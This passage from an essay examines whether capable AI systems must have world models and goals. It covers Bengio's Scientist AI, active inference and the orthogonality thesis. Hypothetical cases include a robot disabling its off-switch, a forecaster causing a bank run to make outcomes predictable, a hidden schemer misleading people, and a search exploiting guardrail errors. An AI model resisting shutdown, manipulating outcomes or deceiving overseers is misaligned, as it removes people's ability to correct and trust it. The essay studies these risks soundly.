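
In a maze task, the experimenter chooses one clear goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that behavioural measures of goal-directedness break down when goals are vague or coarse, when the agent is uncertain, or when several agents act together. For example, an assistant told to "improve the website" has a vague goal.

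*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that there are limits to predicting what an AI will do from its past behaviour, even in much better conditions. It considers an observer who wants to predict what an AI will do somewhere new. The observer knows the AI's goal, knows that it always picks the action it expects to be best, and has unlimited records of its past decisions. The AI also predicts the effects of its decisions perfectly in its usual surroundings.

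Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment A, which works for 40 per cent of patients, and treatment B, which works for 60 per cent.

Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40 per cent of patients have blood pressure at a particular level. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. Bellot and colleagues wrote down two models of the disease that the AI might have learned, both of which fit every record of past patients exactly. In the first, B will work for 80 per cent of the new patients and A for 20 per cent. In the second, A will work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. The AI will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second, and no amount of data about its past choices can show which it has learned.

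They also worked out when an observer can rule out an action. Roughly, this is easier when the new conditions were already common in the old data. In the medical case, an observer can say only that the AI's expected advantage for B over A lies between −0.4 and 0.8. If the AI knows that something about the patients has changed but not how, an observer can't rule out any action.

The same limits apply to what the AI believes about harm. Suppose it prescribes B, and a patient counts as harmed if A would have worked and B doesn't. Given the success rates, the AI could believe that it harms nobody, or that it harms as many as 40 per cent of patients. Under one common definition of fairness, past behaviour can never show whether the AI believes its decisions are fair.

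All of this assumes that the observer knows the AI's goal. But training may leave a system with a goal that only correlated with the intended one during training. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, they can't use past behaviour to rule out anything the system might do in new conditions. If they know that the goals usually agree, they can rule out some behaviour, though less than if they knew the system's goal. Bellot and colleagues' results therefore leave prediction possible, but show that a good track record must be combined with other knowledge, such as knowledge of the system's world model or of how its surroundings work.

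### Why competence takes a world model

A system's goals are hard to infer from its behaviour, but its world model is easier to infer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent machines don't need world models, because the world is its own best model and a machine can simply react to it. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent must have a world model if it is good at a wide enough range of long tasks.

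The theorem assumes a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities that govern what its actions do never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. Goals can also offer alternatives, so a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine or by finding an engineer. The number *n* is the length of the longest sequence, and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With δ = 0.02, the agent succeeds at least 98 per cent as often as the best possible agent on every goal of up to *n* sub-goals.

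The proof gives the agent either-or goals and infers what it expects from which option it chooses. Suppose a stiff door opens 30 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it. The robot must push the door ten times, but first it steps left or right to bet on how often the door will open. If it steps left, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times, and if it steps right, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times.

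When *r* is 2, the bet on "more than 2" wins about 62 per cent of the time, so a good robot steps right. When *r* is 3, the bet on "at most 3" wins about 65 per cent of the time, so it steps left. An observer who sees the robot switch between 2 and 3 can infer that the door opens about three times in ten, without pushing the door or looking inside the robot. By repeating this for every state, action and result, the observer can reconstruct the whole world model from the robot's choices.

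An imperfect robot may choose the wrong side when the two bets are nearly equal, which blurs the switching point. If *P* is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the observer's estimate of it, the error is at most

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a result with *P* = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/49), or about 0.10, if the agent handles goals made up of 51 sub-goals with a failure rate of 0.02. If the agent handles goals made up of 5,001 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.03, even with a failure rate of 0.9.

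Even an agent that usually fails must know a lot, because chance evens out over long sequences and the agent has to get the lopsided bets right. A door that opens half the time, for example, will almost never open on more than 55 per cent of 5,000 pushes. A robot that bet on this happening would almost never succeed, so it would fall short of even a tenth of the best agent's success rate.

The bound also allows large relative errors in an agent's knowledge of rare events. If *P* is 0.001, the maximum error for an agent with *n* = 51 and δ = 0.02 is about 0.006, six times *P*.

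No real agent does well on every goal of a given length, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that did not meet this condition. They trained the agents in random artificial worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the worlds' probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

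The result is different for agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose an agent's goal is for a lamp to be on at the next moment, and it can press one of two buttons. It has to identify which button is more likely to work, but whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent makes no difference to its choice. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of any probability. The sizes matter when an agent plans over several steps, because it has to weigh one chain of chances against another.

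The theorem from Richens and colleagues shows that the agent's policy contains true information about its surroundings, which makes it stronger than some older results that sound similar. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms let theorists describe any sufficiently consistent agent as if it had beliefs and a utility function, but those beliefs can be false, and theorists can assign them even to an agent that acts at random. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 is often cited as proof that anything which controls a system must model it. But as Richens and colleagues explain, under that theorem even a machine that always does the same thing would count as having a model.

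The theorem doesn't show that the agent consults this information when it plans. A vast table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could calculate the probabilities from the table. The policy contains a model in the sense that the model can be calculated from it. We would need the kind of study that Arghal and colleagues carried out to find out whether a system also has a separate model that it searches for good actions, as the chess program does.

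### Random choices, hidden states and new surroundings

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two of the theorem's assumptions. The first was that the agent never acts at random. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two bets about the door would still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but an observer would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The observer can then still recover the model from how often the agent chooses each bet, though the guaranteed error is somewhat larger. The earlier result for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 doesn't extend to agents that may act at random.

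He also found a simpler set of questions that is enough for agents that don't randomise. In each question, the agent chooses whether to bet on a run of successes or a run of misses. Suppose a perfect agent prefers betting on one success to betting on eight misses in a row, but prefers betting on seven misses in a row to betting on one success. The chance of success must then be between about 0.19 and 0.20. As the sequence length *n* grows, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than in the original theorem.

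The second assumption was that the agent can see what state the world is in. Cifuentes proved that the result for randomising agents holds without this assumption, though he acknowledges that this is odd. According to the theorem, even an agent that can't tell any two states apart would have to know how the world works. This is because the goals refer to the true states, which the agent can't see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. After its first choice, it does best by acting at random until the events the goal requires have happened often enough. The result might not hold if the goals mentioned only what the agent observes, or if time were short. The extension therefore gives limited support for applying the theorem to real agents, which usually have deadlines and incomplete information.

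Richens and Everitt proved earlier that an agent that adapts perfectly to enough changes in its surroundings must have learned the true causal model of them, apart from a few finely balanced exceptions. They imagined altering the world in many ways and asking for the agent's best decision after each change. An observer can use the points at which the decision flips to reconstruct which things cause which, and how strongly. If the agent adapts imperfectly, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small shortfalls its error grows in proportion to how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones. They also proved the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can work out good decisions after such changes.

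This theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings they are about, such as classifying an image or diagnosing a disease. It therefore applies to systems that people wouldn't ordinarily describe as trying to change the world. A diagnostic program that stayed accurate in every kind of hospital would need a model of what causes what, even though it only produces labels.

### From competence to knowledge, but not back

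The theorems connect the first two premises of the argument about harm, because they imply that a system that is good at many long tasks must have a reasonable idea of what its actions do, at least for common effects. An agent that could run a company for years, in unfamiliar markets and towards whatever targets its owners set, would need an accurate model of how customers, suppliers and regulators respond to it.

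How far this applies to actual systems is less certain. The real world isn't finite in any useful sense, and its probabilities change, partly because people learn. Competence can also be narrow. A program that carries out long tasks in software must know a lot about software, but the theorems give no reason to think it understands the people who might switch it off. Richens and colleagues expect more realistic worlds to require even more of an agent, which is plausible but unproven.

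The theorems also don't show what a system's final goals are. The agents in Richens and colleagues' proof pursue whatever goal the observer gives them, and the observer needs to know that goal to interpret their choices. The proof would work equally well for an agent that refused every harmful goal, as long as it took the bets about the door.

A system that is broadly competent at goals requiring many steps must have an accurate world model, but a system can have an accurate world model without having any goals. The model predicts results without assigning them any value. Reversing the sign of the chess program's scoring formula gives the program the opposite goal but leaves its model unchanged, and the model would still be correct if the programmer deleted the formula altogether. Whether developers can build powerful systems that remain without goals is a separate question.

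However, it may be easy to add a goal to an accurate model. Richens and colleagues note that such a model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the world. Someone who has the chess program without its scoring formula only needs to write a new formula and run the search.

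## Whether a system can model the world without having goals in it

The argument's second premise fails for systems that only make predictions, and simple systems of this kind exist. A weather model, for example, doesn't choose its forecasts to change the weather. The disagreement is about systems that model far more of the world, including how people will react to their answers. The theorem that broadly capable agents contain world models doesn't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't show that every system with a world model is an agent.

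Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has made the most developed case that a system could know a great deal without having goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a design called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without acting to change it. Bengio compares it to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict where an apple will fall but have no goals. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build Scientist AI.

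### Intelligence without the rest of agency

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness, roughly as defined earlier, is preferring some outcomes to others and acting accordingly.

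They argue that removing any one part greatly reduces the danger. A highly intelligent system with strong goals but no affordances can't affect anything, and one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them for any particular end. Removing all affordances is hard in practice, since a system that answers questions affects the world through the people who read its answers. Scientist AI would have few affordances, because its central component only outputs probabilities, but the case for its safety depends mostly on its lack of goals.

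### Texts as evidence about their authors

Language models first learn to imitate human writing. Bengio points out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that people wrote those texts in pursuit of goals, so a model that imitates the texts also reproduces some of the goals. Developers then reward the model for answers that people approve of, which can teach it to flatter.

Scientist AI would learn from much the same texts, but with different labels. If a website says that the Earth is flat, the training data would include a record that the website said so, with the source and date, and that record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results would be entered as facts. The network, which LawZero calls the Predictor, would learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given everything in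 the records.

Suppose an advertisement says that a battery lasts ten hours. The Predictor might estimate that the company would say this 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. If the claim started at a probability of 50 per cent, the advertisement would raise it only to about 61 per cent. A model trained to imitate would instead learn to write advertisements. The design requires the Predictor to consider "the battery lasts ten hours" as a possible explanation whenever a record contains that claim, so that it assesses the battery as well as the company.

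A user could then ask whether something is true instead of asking what a person would say. This works only if the network learns the intended meaning of "true". In psychology or history, nearly all the records are people's claims, so the network has to carry the meaning over from subjects such as mathematics, where its training data includes plain facts. It might instead learn that "true" means "what a careful expert would write". In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said he couldn't completely rule out this kind of drift in meaning and suggested testing for it.

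### No credit for a prediction's effects

A predictor could also acquire goals from the way its developers score it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast the result of the match. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly.

The proposed remedy is consequence-invariance, which means that training may not reward, rank or select a predictor for anything that happens when people use its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and developers choose between saved versions using those records alone. The rule also excludes rewards for effects that the predictor merely anticipates. The predictor may still learn what its answers would lead to, as it learns about anything else.

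Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, state a stronger condition mathematically. Imagine relabelling the possible futures so that the past and all the prior probabilities stay the same, for example by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. If σ is the relabelling and ν(*Q*′ | *Q*) is the chance that a training step turns predictor *Q* into predictor *Q*′, then consequence-invariant training satisfies

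ν(σ*Q*′ | σ*Q*) = ν(*Q*′ | *Q*)

Accuracy alone doesn't stop a predictor from steering events. In one example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The predictor announces the chance of a move up, and if it announces anything between 25 and 75 per cent, that becomes the actual chance. It could announce 75 per cent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above. Every forecast would be correct, and together they would push the number towards 10.

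A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this. It has to treat up and down as mirror images, so if it gives 75 per cent at −5, it must give 25 per cent at 5. It could still push the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

They also apply the condition only to the training process, because a partly trained predictor is bound to make some lopsided errors. If the starting point is symmetric too, a predictor that pushes the number towards 10 and one that pushes it towards −10 are equally likely to emerge. Training then favours neither goal, but the predictor could still be likely to end up with one of them. The case for safety therefore also needs an argument that such predictors are rare.

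### The 2026 safety bound

Bengio illustrated this rarity in his talk with the game of Go. If about one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, a player who moves at random has a chance of about 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, of playing well throughout. He argues that predictors which steer the world towards difficult goals are similarly rare among all possible predictors. But Go programs learn to win because their training rewards winning. Rarity makes goal-directed predictors unlikely only if training doesn't favour them, so the argument also needs consequence-invariance.

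The formal version starts with a harmful event that the designers specify, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of this event if the system gives an answer and if it gives none, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, its answers together raise the event's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by more than a set limit.

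Bengio and colleagues then sort predictors into bands with similar training loss, meaning that they are about equally far from the ideal answers. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

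If at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, then the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Whichever band training ends up in, the share of dangerous predictors there is at most the product of those two numbers, so the average over all the bands can't be higher.

The hard part is showing that the two numbers are small. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only by misjudging 100 replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say this is only an illustration and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Assuming independence favours their case, because a network that had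 learned one false rule, such as "flattery never hurts anyone", might make all 10,000 errors together.

*R* is also hard to measure where it matters most, among networks that predict people extremely well. The disagreement is about how many of these networks predict with machinery that also plans. Almost no random network predicts the world well, so researchers can't find accurate ones to study by sampling at random. For *C*, Bengio and colleagues argue that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only through accidental correlations. They accept that neither *R* nor *C* can be calculated directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a low estimate of *R*, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it.

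The safety case also requires that the ideal predictor itself be safe behind the guardrail, that staying silent be a safe default, and that nobody has chosen the data to produce a harmful result. The theorem measures danger by the ideal predictor's probabilities rather than by what would really happen, so it doesn't count hazards that the records don't reveal. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, groups of interacting predictors, or agents built on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues don't supply an algorithm for labelling the texts either. The bound usefully replaces a vague hope with two quantities that people can argue about, but it doesn't give a value for either.

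### A forecast that changes its subject

People act on forecasts, so a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. If a trusted system announces a chance of 50 per cent or less, nervous depositors calm down and the true chance falls to 10 per cent. If it announces more than 50 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance rises to 98 per cent.

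Only two announcements match the chance of failure they produce, 10 per cent and 98 per cent. Bengio and colleagues write this condition as a fixed point, in which the announced probability *q* equals the probability of failure given that the system announces *q*. Both answers are honest, and the system can't use the evidence about the bank to choose between them.

| Rule for choosing | Announcement | Resulting chance of failure |
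|---|---|---|
| Smallest expected error | 98% | 98% |
| Least commitment about the future | 10% | 10% |
| Least harm | 10% | 10% |
| What would happen with no announcement | 20% | 10% |
| Stay silent | None | 20% |

The first rule, which rewards a system for how its published forecasts turn out, is the dangerous one. If the probability of a run after publication matches the forecast *q*, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.09 for the first answer and about 0.02 for the second. Even if nobody gave the system a goal concerning banks, it would therefore learn to cause the run, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict.

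Fornasiere and colleagues mention the second rule as a way to choose without regard to consequences, but a choice made that way can still cause harm. In this case the rule picks the harmless answer, because 10 per cent is closer to 50 per cent than 98 per cent. If the two stable answers had been 2 and 90 per cent, it would have picked 90 per cent, which would have started the run.

The fourth rule resembles a suggestion in Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal to ask the AI for predictions about an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. The system then has no reason to influence events, but its answer of 20 per cent is wrong for the real world, where people read it.

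In the 2026 design, the Predictor only answers questions such as "how likely is the bank to fail if you announce 98 per cent?" A surrounding program, the scaffold, selects an announcement by explicit rules that people can audit. It may choose the safer of two stable answers, and the guardrail would block the announcement of 98 per cent, which multiplies the odds of failure by 196 compared with saying nothing. Some questions have no stable answer, as when a warning of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home. The scaffold would then look for the announcement that comes closest to being right.

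This is a good reply to the worry about hidden goals, since the preference for a solvent bank is written down where people can inspect it. But that preference also means the complete system isn't neutral. The approach also depends on accurate answers about announcements that nobody has ever made, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting such answers an open problem.

### Predicting agents without becoming one

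A system that predicts what a fraudster will do next has to model how fraudsters plan. Critics worry that a network trained to do this might develop an internal planner with its own goals, which would answer honestly most of the time but mislead people when it mattered.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can represent a planner without being one. If the evidence suggested a hidden schemer, an honest predictor would assign a high probability to the schemer's harmful acts, and the guardrail would become stricter. A network that was itself scheming would have to give wrong answers to many questions about harm, which training penalises. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long schemes harder. Its longer reasoning consists of explicit statements that people can read, each with an assigned probability.

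The penalty offers less protection if a few answers are decisive, because a network that was wrong on ten crucial questions and right on a billion others would have nearly the same average loss as an honest one. The safety argument therefore covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might hold information that never appears in its written statements. Researchers call the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge", and the design solves only part of it. Bengio claims only that, with enough data and computing power, the system would not confidently assert a falsehood, though it might leave out information it holds.

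### Attaching the predictor to a goal

Even a predictor with no goals would be easy to turn into an agent. A short program could use it to estimate how likely the coffee is to arrive under each of a robot's plans, then carry out the plan with the highest probability. The combined system would be equivalent to Russell's robot, even though the predictor only supplied accurate predictions.

The guardrail is meant to catch some of this. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a set of steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, then a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system doesn't answer. The guardrail works only as long as the people running the system want to keep it. Bengio accepts that somebody could remove it, and he regards that as a problem for governments.

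He has also come to see an advantage in how easily a predictor can be turned into an agent. In an April 2026 interview with the organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the honest predictor could become a safe agent. The agent would estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the coffee robot's safety goal were that people can still switch it off, disabling the switch would score zero. If nobody had thought to include that goal, disabling the switch would still score highest.

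A second difficulty is that searching for good plans also finds the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, a search through a million harmful plans will turn up about 100 that it approves, and an agent looking for high scores may well choose one of them. Bengio proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, as one network answering two kinds of question, and keeping the agent away from plans about which the guardrail is uncertain. He said the mathematics of the predictor's safety could be reused for this. The theorem published that July doesn't cover such agents, so it doesn't prove they would be safe. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

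### Active inference

Bengio's design assumes that predicting the world and changing it are separate tasks. Active inference, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats them as two ways for living things to reduce the mismatch between what they predict and what they sense. Someone who expects her cup to be on the desk and sees that it isn't can reduce the mismatch by revising her expectation or by getting the cup and putting it there.

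Friston's measure of the mismatch is called free energy. If *o* is what the system observes and *s* is the hidden state of the world, it is

*F* = D[*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)] − log *p*(*o*)

The first term measures how far the system's belief, *q*, is from the best belief it could form from its observation. Perception reduces this term. The second term is surprise, which is large when the system's model, *p*, gave the observation a low probability. The system can reduce surprise by learning a different model or by acting to get a less surprising observation next time, but not by revising *q*.

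The theory treats a preference for an observation as an expectation of it, not as a separate desire. For example, the human body "expects" a temperature of about 37 degrees Celsius. A lower temperature is surprising, and shivering helps to remove the surprise by warming the body. If this is right, modelling the world and wanting something from it use the same mechanism, and one might doubt that engineers could build a system that only models the world.

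A small example casts doubt on that inference. Suppose a heating robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to finding the room warm and 0.1 to finding it cold. The room is cold, so the robot's surprise is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. It can turn on the heater, which will reduce its surprise to −log 0.9, or about 0.1. Or it can learn that the room is usually cold and assign that a probability of 0.9, which reduces its surprise by the same amount. Reducing prediction error therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer either option. It will reliably turn on the heater only if something stops it from learning to expect a cold room.

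An expectation that evidence can't change is effectively a goal. It would be a defect in a model of how things are, and researchers who build active-inference agents usually keep such expectations separate from the agent's model of the world. They give the agent one set of probabilities for how the world works and another for the observations it is supposed to bring about. The logarithm of the second set serves as a utility function. Deleting that set would leave a working model of the world, as deleting the chess program's scoring formula would.

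### The dark room

The best-known objection to Friston's theory is that, if it were true, animals would look for a dark, silent room and stay there. Nothing unexpected would happen to them in the room, so their prediction error should be close to zero.

Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012, in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, that surprise depends on the creature. An animal whose model includes regular meals will find the dark room more and more surprising as it gets hungry, while a creature adapted to caves may not. This explains why animals leave, but only because they expect meals, and that expectation comes from evolution and not from the pursuit of accuracy. An animal that cared only about predicting correctly could learn to expect hunger instead. Critics add that a theorist can explain any behaviour by supposing that the creature expected to behave that way.

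So accuracy alone doesn't supply goals such as food or warmth. The dark room does show how it could supply a different one. Take a robot with no fixed expectations, and reward it over time for how well it predicts what its own camera will show next. On a busy street it might give a probability of 0.5 to what happens next, for a score of log 0.5, or about −0.69. In a dark room it can give a probability of 1 and score 0. Training will favour a robot that goes to the room, and one with enough power might do better still by emptying the street. (Some designs add a reward for learning new things, which draws an agent out of the room but also gives it another reason to act.)

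If its developers instead scored the robot on a fixed set of recordings, it would gain nothing by going to the dark room. Accuracy becomes a goal when a system can influence the observations its developers will judge it on, and training rewards it for doing so. Consequence-invariance is meant to prevent this, and it restricts developers as well as their algorithms. A company that ran two versions of a forecasting system for a year and kept the one with the better record would break the rule. In the bank example, the company would probably keep the version that announced 98 per cent.

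## Whether knowing what is good gives an agent a motive to do it

The third premise of the argument is that accurate knowledge does not by itself give a system good goals. Some philosophers would reject it because they think anyone who really knows an act is wrong has some motive not to do it. If that is true of machines, a system that learned enough about right and wrong would come to have better goals.

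### Beliefs, desires and Hume

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes, and the detective can fix it by changing a word.

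Beliefs, like the detective's notes, should match the world, so evidence that the world is different counts against them. Desires are like the shopping list in that the world should come to match them. Someone who wants a warm room needn't stop wanting it when she finds the room cold. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The heating robot described earlier could reduce its surprise either way, by learning to expect a cold room or by turning on the heater.

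The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes that an antibiotic cures a certain infection. She will take it only if she also thinks she has the infection and wants to get better, or thinks she ought to. On Hume's view, the belief that something is right also moves a person to act only when combined with a desire.

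Direction of fit seems to support Hume. A moral belief that could motivate people by itself would have to change to match the facts, as beliefs do, and also persist until the facts changed to match it, as desires do. Hume's critics reply that one state of mind can do both if it has two objects. A kind person's state of mind can be both a belief that her friend *ought to get* help, which evidence could change, and a desire for her friend *to get* help.

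Examples haven't settled whether a belief can move someone to act without a separate desire. Two people may both believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, yet only one gives. Hume's followers say the person who doesn't give lacks the desire to, while his critics say she has some competing motive or differs in her other beliefs. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau describes a woman who enrols in law school because she wrongly believes she wants to be a lawyer. He thinks this belief moved her to enrol. A follower of Hume can answer that she enrolled because she wanted to please her parents.

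The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hume's view as probably still the dominant one. It also cites a neuroscience review in which Schroeder and colleagues concluded that beliefs without desires do not appear to control people's moral behaviour. But the review is about human brains, and engineers may be able to build minds that work differently.

### Bostrom's case for orthogonality

Bostrom's main argument for the orthogonality thesis is that a search for effective plans can serve any goal. The chess program described earlier is a small example, since reversing the sign of its scoring formula makes it pick losing moves as skillfully as it picked winning ones.

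The orthogonality thesis is that "more or less" any level of intelligence can go with "more or less" any final goal, which allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not be able to represent a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom also warns against assuming that other minds will want what we want. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists seem to have assumed that any creature would notice the women's attractiveness and respond to it. An alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake.

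Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the thesis in *Orthogonality*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a mind that could work out how to make huge numbers of tiny titanium cubes if somebody paid it enough. In another mind, the same calculations could directly control its actions. That mind would make cubes for their own sake, and it could still get top marks in an ethics exam. In *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, they add that such a machine would have no false beliefs to correct. It would know that cubes do not make people happy, but it would choose actions by how many cubes they produce.

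The thesis fits well with Hume's view, but Bostrom denies that it depends on it. Suppose that some moral beliefs can move an agent without any help from desire. He gives three ways in which the thesis could still be true:

- The agent might have other desires that are strong enough to override the moral belief.
- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would move it.
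- Its design might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

Bostrom makes a similar reply to philosophers who think some goals are irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, the skills that would make a machine powerful.

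This makes the thesis easier to defend but also limits what it shows. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people argue that an intelligent agent with terrible goals is possible, then write as if they had shown that such agents are likely. Bostrom's paper, however, states that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a machine any particular goal. The third premise of the argument about harm requires only the weaker claim that such agents are possible. To estimate how likely bad goals are, we would need to know how developers train their systems.

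### Moral judgements that come with a motive

Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least slightly motivated to do it. Externalists think such judgments usually come with motivation only because most people have some further desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be good.

The philosopher Michael Smith defends internalism by pointing to what happens when people change their minds about what is right. Suppose a woman regularly protests against a practice, and a friend convinces her that it isn't wrong. We would expect her to stop protesting. An internalist can explain this easily, because the motive came with the judgement. An externalist might say that she always wanted to do what is right, whatever that turned out to be. Smith objects that this makes good people sound strange, as if they helped their friends only because helping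 friends is right. Sigrun Svavarsdottir, an externalist, replies that a wish to be moral can lead someone to care about her friends, and that she can then go on caring about them without that wish.

Even if internalism is true, the motive may be too weak to change what the agent does. Internalists today generally accept that other desires can outweigh a moral motive. The coffee robot scored going straight to the counter at 0.95 and disabling its switch at 1. Suppose it judges that disabling the switch is wrong, and this judgement lowers that plan's score by 0.01. The plan still scores 0.99, so the robot disables the switch. The judgement would have to lower the score by more than 0.05 to change the robot's decision.

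In the *Republic*, Plato gives philosopher-kings unchecked power because their education has taught them what goodness is. J. L. Mackie read Plato as holding that anyone who knows the good will pursue it, whatever else they want. If so, a superintelligence that knew the good would be safe for the same reason as the philosopher-kings. Mackie thought that objective values would need this strange power to move us, and concluded that there are no such values. Many of his critics believe in moral facts but deny that they have this power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected the idea that knowing what morality requires produces an overriding motive.

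Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three conditions for moral facts to stop a machine from doing harm. Moral facts must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each an even chance and treated them as independent would put the probability that all three are true at only 12.5 per cent.

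A machine that met all three conditions might still be dangerous to us. Häggström cites a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about what would follow if the true morality required maximizing pleasure. A machine that obeyed that morality would turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so the machine would replace us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

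An agent's goals might also change as it reflects and settle in one of several places, an idea Häggström credits to Stuart Armstrong. This view lies between complete freedom of goals and a single true morality. If it is right, designers could not choose just any lasting goal for a system, but they could try to start it near a good one.

### The charge that the argument uses two kinds of intelligence

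Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end, can be combined with any goal. They object that the machines in the standard argument have a different kind of intelligence. A superintelligence is supposed to outperform people at nearly everything, and people can ask whether their own goals are worth pursuing. A machine that can do this too might give up a terrible goal.

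Müller and Cannon point out that a chess program represents only its board. To threaten anyone, it would have to look beyond the game and realise that electricity, computers and people affect its chances of winning. An adult playing a child can also look beyond the game. She may see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligent Go player could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

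Häggström replies that the machine could consider both thoughts and still reject the second. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false. The claim that something is more important than winning at Go is also false if "more important" means "more useful for winning at Go". This reply overlooks that the machine could also correctly work out what people mean by "important". But it would then need a reason to act on people's standard.

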